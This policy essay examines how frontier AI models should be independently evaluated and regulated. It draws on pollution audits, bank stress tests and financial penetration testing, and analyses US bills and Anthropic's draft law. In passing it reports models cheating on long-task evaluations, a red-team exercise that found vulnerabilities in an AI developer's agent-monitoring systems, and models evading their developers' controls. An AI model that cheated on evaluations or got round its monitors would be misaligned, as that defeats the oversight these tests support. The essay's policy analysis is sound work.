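The most useful finding for AI is that the same firms behaved differently under different rules. A legislature doesn't have to find unusually brave evaluators if it can stop developers from choosing and paying them. The experiment also shows that certification and compulsory rotation, both popular proposals for AI, can fail when nobody repeats the measurements.

Rechecking will be harder for AI tests than for chimney emissions because AI evaluators have no standard method. Two chemists who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. METR estimated the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half its attempts, measured by how long they would take a person. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating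 as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Two honest evaluators could therefore differ by a factor of more than 20, and it would be unfair to cut either one's pay for the difference.

AI is easier to recheck in another respect, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day but a saved copy of a model stays the same. A second team could take that copy, repeat the first team's tests from its logs, and then spend a week trying to draw out abilities those tests didn't reveal. If these rechecks often found dangerous abilities that an evaluator had missed, the evaluator should get less work. Any bonus should reward results that match a careful recheck, as Gujarat's did, because a bonus for finding danger would encourage exaggeration.

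Random assignment also works less well when there are few testers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. But if only three organizations can test for biological weapons and one of them advises Tarn, the draw is between the other two.

The pollution results probably apply least to AI. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the regulator had limits and enforced them. Honest evaluations of AI models might have much less effect where a developer can lawfully ignore them.

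### Bank stress tests

Large banks have faced regular tests since the 2008 financial crisis. In the United States, the Federal Reserve devises a hypothetical recession and estimates each bank's losses with its own models, using data the bank supplies. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment reached 10 percent and house prices fell by a third. The largest banks take the test every year, and those with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets generally take it every two years.

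A bad result is expensive for a bank. Since 2020, how much capital a bank loses in the imaginary recession has helped determine how much extra capital it must hold, with a minimum of 2.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, each additional percentage point means holding another $10 billion. A bank that doesn't meet its requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

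There is decent evidence that bank stress tests give investors new information. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found unusually large share-price movements and heavier trading when the results came out. It is harder to show that the tests prevent bank failures, because regulators tightened many other rules at the same time.

Banks also learn to predict their test results. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014. A bank that can predict its result can move toward risks the test doesn't measure well. Partly for this reason, the Federal Reserve kept much of its modeling secret for years. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the process was unfairly opaque, and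 in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and taking comments on its scenarios.

The European Union's bank stress test, usually held every two years, leaves more to the banks. Authorities write the scenario, but banks project their own losses and supervisors then challenge the figures. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 rounds in *Modeling Your Stress Away*. They found that the banks whose losses would have risen most under the 2016 scenario also made the model changes that reduced projected losses the most. A developer that writes its own dangerous-capability tests has the same opportunity to adjust its methods in its own favor.

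A test can also miss the danger that matters. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had grown so quickly that its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because the severe scenarios used at the time had interest rates falling.

Fixed tests have done worse. Before 2008, a US regulator stress-tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac using a model set out in its rules. The companies passed and then needed a government rescue. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator had never updated the model's estimates and that its house-price scenario was too mild.

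This history suggests that a public body should write at least some of the AI tests, give them to every developer, and change them each year. It could publish the scoring rules and the kinds of attack it tests for, but keep the questions secret. It should also reserve part of each round for dangers that nobody tested for last time.

### Hired attackers in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their computer defenses. Most must run ordinary tests on important systems at least once a year. Firms that regulators consider most important must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which skilled hackers imitate a real attacker, at least every three years. A regulator can change that interval for a particular firm.

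An outside company first researches who is likely to attack the firm and how. The hackers then attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. The regulator approves the scope, follows the test, and certifies that the test met the rules. The test has no pass mark, but the firm must write a plan for fixing what the hackers found.

Under DORA, a firm may use its own employees as the hackers if the regulator agrees, but every third test must use outsiders. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outsiders. The firm still chooses and pays these outsiders, which creates a conflict of interest. To address this, DORA sets qualification rules for testers and involves officials throughout the test, so a weak test is harder to hide than if officials saw only the final report.

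The evidence that this works is thinner than the evidence for stress tests. DORA's first three-year cycle doesn't end until January 2028. The Bank of England has run a similar program, CBEST, since 2014, and its published findings describe weaknesses such as poor control over who can access what, many of which keep appearing at different firms. The tests clearly find problems, but we lack good evidence that they reduce successful attacks.

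In the closest AI equivalent so far, a three-week exercise, a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. AI regulators could copy DORA's realism and its official observers, but its three-year interval would be too long. If the best models' abilities double every 7.1 months, as UK AISI's cyber results roughly imply, they would grow about 34-fold between tests.

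### Which remedies would help?

Licensing keeps out people who can't do the work. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verification organizations by January 2028, according to TNW. But Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and that didn't keep them honest. Licensing deters bad work only if officials find out about it and are willing to withdraw the license, so a licensing law should also fund rechecks.

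Rechecking one assessment in five, as in Gujarat, would mean 12 rechecks a year for five developers. By the estimates above, these would cost about $11 million, or three-quarters of CAISI's current $15 million appropriation. CAISI could easily afford them with the $100 million a year that two members of Congress have proposed.

Under pooled funding, every covered developer would pay a fee into a fund that pays the evaluators. Developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly, and the fund could also cover computing costs, so evaluators wouldn't depend on free credits from the company they are examining. The Massachusetts bill provides for such a pool but lets the developer choose the evaluator, so Tarn could still pick the most lenient firm and have the fund pay for it.

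Having the government assign evaluators would probably do more than any other remedy to protect one who writes a harsh report. An official could draw the evaluator at random from a list of those qualified for each category of risk, and Tarn could object only to a proven conflict of interest or a security problem. If too few evaluators qualify for a real draw, the official could rotate them instead. Officials might favor friends or avoid troublesome critics, so they should publish the list and the reason for each choice.

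Assigning evaluators would achieve little without minimum access rights. An evaluator assigned to Tarn could still get only three days and a shared connection. The law could guarantee the EU code's 20 business days, a version of the model with the safeguards off, and enough computing to finish the planned tests. It should also let the evaluator choose which dates and records to examine, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do. Legislators could start from AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations that is mentioned in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

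The easiest remedy is to let evaluators publish their disagreements. If Tarn can't suppress or edit an evaluator's dissent, then customers, journalists and courts can use it. METR's review of Anthropic's report shows that this can work without a statute. But an evaluator who needs Tarn's permission to return has a reason to tone down its criticism, so a right to publish is much more useful when Tarn can't replace the evaluator.

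Access rights should come first, because every kind of outside tester needs them. Assignment and pooled payment should then come together.

### A market or a public tester?

The FRONTIER Act relies on a market of licensed private verifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this market would attract former AI company engineers, insurance experts and staff from government institutes. The government would set the goals, and competing firms would work out how best to meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed this idea in 2023. Firms could change their methods without a new statute, and if one firm overlooked a danger, a rival with a different approach might find it.

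Verifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer doesn't want a verifier that finds problems that are expensive to fix. King is right that developers also don't want one that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. In Gujarat, though, competition among auditors drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. King's answer is that the Commerce Department could take away the license of a firm that did biased or shoddy work, but to prove that the work was shoddy, the department would need people who can test a model themselves.

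Khan argues for a public tester. Governments usually rely on private assessors when they have too much to assess themselves, as with the many cloud computing services that US agencies buy. With roughly five frontier laboratories, a government body could do the work directly. It might be quicker to set up than a new industry, it would have no client to please, and it could work close to classified data. The estimate of 65 specialists for five developers supports Khan's argument, since UK AISI already has more technical staff than that.

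A public tester also has weaknesses. It can't match what AI companies pay, and if it hires from those companies, it needs rules about who may test a former employer's model. A president who dislikes its findings can cut its budget or replace its director. It can also delay releases. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, but Khan points out that this check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. And if there is only one tester, the dangers it overlooks may go undetected.

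For the next few years, testing would probably work better if a public body ran a common set of secret tests on every covered developer's strongest model, assigned private evaluators to do the rest, and rechecked a share of their work. Developers would keep testing constantly, since no one else can do it during training. If the number of covered developers grew toward fifteen, the private evaluators could take on more of the testing while the public body continued to recheck their work.

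## What should follow from a worrying result?

An honest evaluation protects nobody if the developer can ignore the result. A law therefore has to specify what happens after a worrying result, who decides, and how sure they have to be.

Suppose Tarn repeats its laboratory trial on a new model a month before the planned release, and again 10 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 without it. This difference is worrying but not statistically significant.

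### Six possible consequences

Existing laws and proposals contain an example of each consequence, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Consequence | Example | Who decides | Standard of proof | Does Tarn's trial meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the result | California's SB 53 | Developer | None; a summary is due whatever the result | Yes |
| Notify a regulator | Anthropic's draft federal bill | Outside evaluator | Imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | Probably not |
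| Add safeguards | EU AI Act | European Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Perhaps, if the Commission's own evaluation agrees |
| Delay release | California's SB 1047, vetoed | Developer, then a court | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Arguable |
| Withdraw the model | EU AI Act | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Perhaps, if Tarn had already released it |
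| Stop development | FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Probably not |

The standard of proof for a response should depend on how much harm it would do if it were a mistake and how easily it could be undone. Publishing the trial or tightening Tarn's filters would do little harm, so an inconclusive result is enough to justify either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on could harm patients, and a long halt to development could ruin the company, so those steps should require stronger evidence.

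The most sensible response to Tarn's result is a delay long enough to repeat the trial. If the model does raise the success rate from 10 to 25 percent, a trial with about 100 people in each group would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. An eight-week delay might cost Tarn $50 million in sales, about half its revenue for that period.

An order to stop development would have to specify which work must stop. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and was not responding to an incident. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a delay postpones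 dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if other research continues.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also proposed a delay that wouldn't depend on test results. According to the passage Lifland quotes, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. That would leave enough time for an eight-week laboratory trial.

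### California's vetoed release ban

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which tied a model's release to its developer's assessment of risk. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety protocol before training and make sure they could shut the model down completely.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. Examples included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The developer also had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. It had to review its procedures every year and, from 2026, hire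 an outside auditor annually.

Tarn would first have decided for itself whether 10 successes against 4 amounted to an unreasonable risk. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could ask a court for an order. The largest fines applied only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or $15 million if Tarn had spent $150 million.

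In his veto message, Governor Newsom gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. It applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. Newsom also wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

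The first objection is sound, as Wren's cheap hacking model shows, but it is a reason to cover more models. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, leaves the same gap. LawAI, a legal research institute, identified another weakness in SB 1047: its final draft had few ways to update its rules.

SB 53 left out SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement and annual audit. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Illinois has since required an audit, but none of the three state laws stops a developer from releasing a model after a worrying result.

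### Two models restricted without a testing law

The federal government has already restricted models without a law designed for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export control law. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, and the administration gave no public explanation.

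Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that Anthropic had good reason to think it could release Fable without permission, because the president's order on AI had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

Opponents of a formal power to block releases warn that it would lead to slow approvals and protect large companies. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, quotes one who says that requiring approval before release would raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators' hands. Those are real drawbacks, but the June order shows that an administration can use a similar power without a statute. A statute could at least require the government to cite a test result and meet a stated standard.

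### The Senate's duty of care

Three senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They have not published its text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report that the bill would let developers challenge such a decision in federal court and would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

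Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting its duty of care, which means taking reasonable precautions. This power could matter as much as the power to block. If Tarn had to provide such proof, its 200-question virology exam would be poor evidence, though better than no test at all.

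The duty might cover only risks a developer knows about, or also those it should have discovered. If it covers only known risks, Tarn would be legally safer if it never ran the trial. Klobuchar has said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models, which would reduce this incentive not to test.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the November election.

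### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. According to Rijo (2026), *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the bill covers developers above 10^25 FLOP with $500 million in revenue. These developers would have to publish frameworks and undergo periodic evaluations by outsiders registered with the Commerce Department.

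The two proposals differ most in who has to go to court.

| | Senate negotiators' bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The government | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds | The government judges the model unsafe; details unsettled | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed catastrophe |
| Who has to go to court | The developer, to challenge a block | The Commerce Department, to obtain one |
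| Length of a block | Not public | 45 days |

The catastrophe must meet the same casualty or damage threshold as in California's law. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). By that description, a model that helped only with radiological weapons, as Amazon's did before retraining, would not qualify.

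"Imminent" is an even bigger obstacle. Tarn's trial may show that the model helps beginners with laboratory work, but even 30 successes out of 40 wouldn't show that anyone is about to use it to make a weapon. A judge might accept that releasing such a model to millions of people makes the risk imminent, but the Commerce Department would have to win that argument first.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft doesn't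 tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft could make blocking a model harder than it is now, because it would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that halting a model is a substantial power that needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Anthropic promised to revise the preemption wording as well.

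A company that lost the use of two models in June has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. But California set its 50-casualty threshold to decide which risks developers must assess and report. Using the same threshold to decide when the government may intervene, and also requiring the risk to be "imminent", makes that power almost useless until an attack is close.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists a better version of this power as one option, a provisional block that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block first and argue in court soon afterward. This seems the best compromise, because a mistaken block would cost Tarn a few weeks of sales, while model weights released by mistake could never be recalled.

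On November 30, two months after the last edit to the leaked draft, Amodei called for a broader power. In the passage Lifland quotes, the government could use a well-defined process to block releases, internal use and training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports the power but expects disputed judgment calls under any process, because no one can measure these risks well. Khan notes that under OpenAI's federal proposal, the evaluator would have no power to block a release.

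### The reward for weak testing

Developers gain by testing badly if a worrying result can delay a release but a missing result can't. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Tarn's new model has a dangerous capability. A thorough set of evaluations would cost $11 million and have a 90 percent chance of finding the capability if it exists. A weak set would cost $1 million and have a 20 percent chance. Finding it with either set would lead to the $50 million delay.

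| | Thorough testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tests | $11 million | $1 million |
| Chance of a dangerous finding | 18% | 4% |
| Expected cost of delay | $9 million | $2 million |
| Total expected cost | $20 million | $3 million |

Tarn saves $17 million by testing weakly. If a regulator rechecked one in five assessments and always recognized a weak one, the fine would have to exceed $85 million to cancel that saving. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small. The EU's maximum for Tarn, $21 million, would be enough only if regulators caught more than four in five weak assessments.

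These figures leave out the consequences if the model later contributed to a disaster. Tarn's managers presumably don't want to hurt anyone, and victims could sue. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. The threat of lawsuits would encourage better testing, but Tarn couldn't pay for a disaster costing many billions of dollars. That threat could also discourage testing, because a report showing that Tarn knew of the danger would be a victim's best evidence.

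**Minimum test standards** reduce how much a developer can save by choosing a weak test. If the weakest lawful test cost $6 million and found the danger 70 percent of the time, Tarn would save only $7 million by choosing it. But a developer can follow the wording of a standard and still test badly, and Anthropic's leaked draft wouldn't let the regulator set or update a standard.

Penalties for failing to test work best when they include more than fines. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a required evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. The agency could seek to stop the developer from releasing further models until the problem was fixed. If being caught with a weak test cost Tarn the same $50 million delay as a dangerous finding, weak testing would stop being profitable once regulators caught a little over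 a third of weak tests. Blocking releases is more promising than imposing very large fines because it makes an inadequate test about as costly as a bad result.

**Legal protection for honest reports** should cover both people and companies. Anthropic's framework would protect employees and contractors who raise concerns, whereas California's special protections don't cover contractors. Protection for companies could follow the example of US aviation, where pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. That protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

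An AI law could similarly promise that Tarn won't be fined merely because its model has a dangerous capability, as long as Tarn reports it promptly. The protection shouldn't cover what Tarn does next. Otherwise, Tarn could report that its model helps beginners make pathogens, keep selling it without new safeguards, and use the report as a defense.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

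Tarn can publish most of what the public needs to judge its trial without teaching anyone to make a pathogen. It can report the number of people in each group, their training, the baseline and the success rates. It should give the regulator everything, but withhold from the public the instructions the model gave, especially any advice that got a participant past a step where others failed.

Cyber results need different treatment because suppliers can repair the flaws a model finds. Tarn should tell the regulator and the supplier at once, then publish the details once the flaw is repaired or a fixed deadline passes, which security researchers often set at 90 days. Without a deadline, a slow supplier could keep a serious flaw secret while criminals found it for themselves.

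Redactions can reveal information too. If Tarn normally publishes its biology results but blacks out the whole section for a new model, attackers will guess that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's framework would have developers note the nature of each redaction, which helps accountability but makes this problem slightly worse. A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying which details every developer must withhold, whatever the result.

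### Can the government compel disclosure?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most lenient when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985. Laws that make companies express opinions on contested subjects usually face much stricter review.

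In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found that parts of two California laws probably violated the First Amendment. The provision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The one in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The court applied the First Amendment even though the assessments went to the state and not the public.

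Tarn could cite the second case against a law that made it state how much catastrophic risk its model poses. Its objection to reporting how many people succeeded with and without the model would be much weaker. The California cases also involved judgments about lawful speech, whereas a capability test concerns help with weapons and cyberattacks. A court might find that difference decisive, but legislators shouldn't count on it.

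A careful statute would make developers report facts, such as which version they tested, how many attempts they made and what happened. The outside evaluator could give, in its own name, an opinion about the risk. The Massachusetts bill does some of this but also makes the developer describe how much risk remains. Legislators could put that duty in a separate clause, so that the requirement to report facts would survive if a court struck that clause down.

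A developer might also object that a ban on publishing weights is a prior restraint, meaning that the government is blocking speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but accepted that the government may have an interest in what code does. Weights are harder to defend as expression, since hardly anyone reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. The government would still have a better chance of defending a temporary order based on a specific test result than an unexplained order like the one in June.
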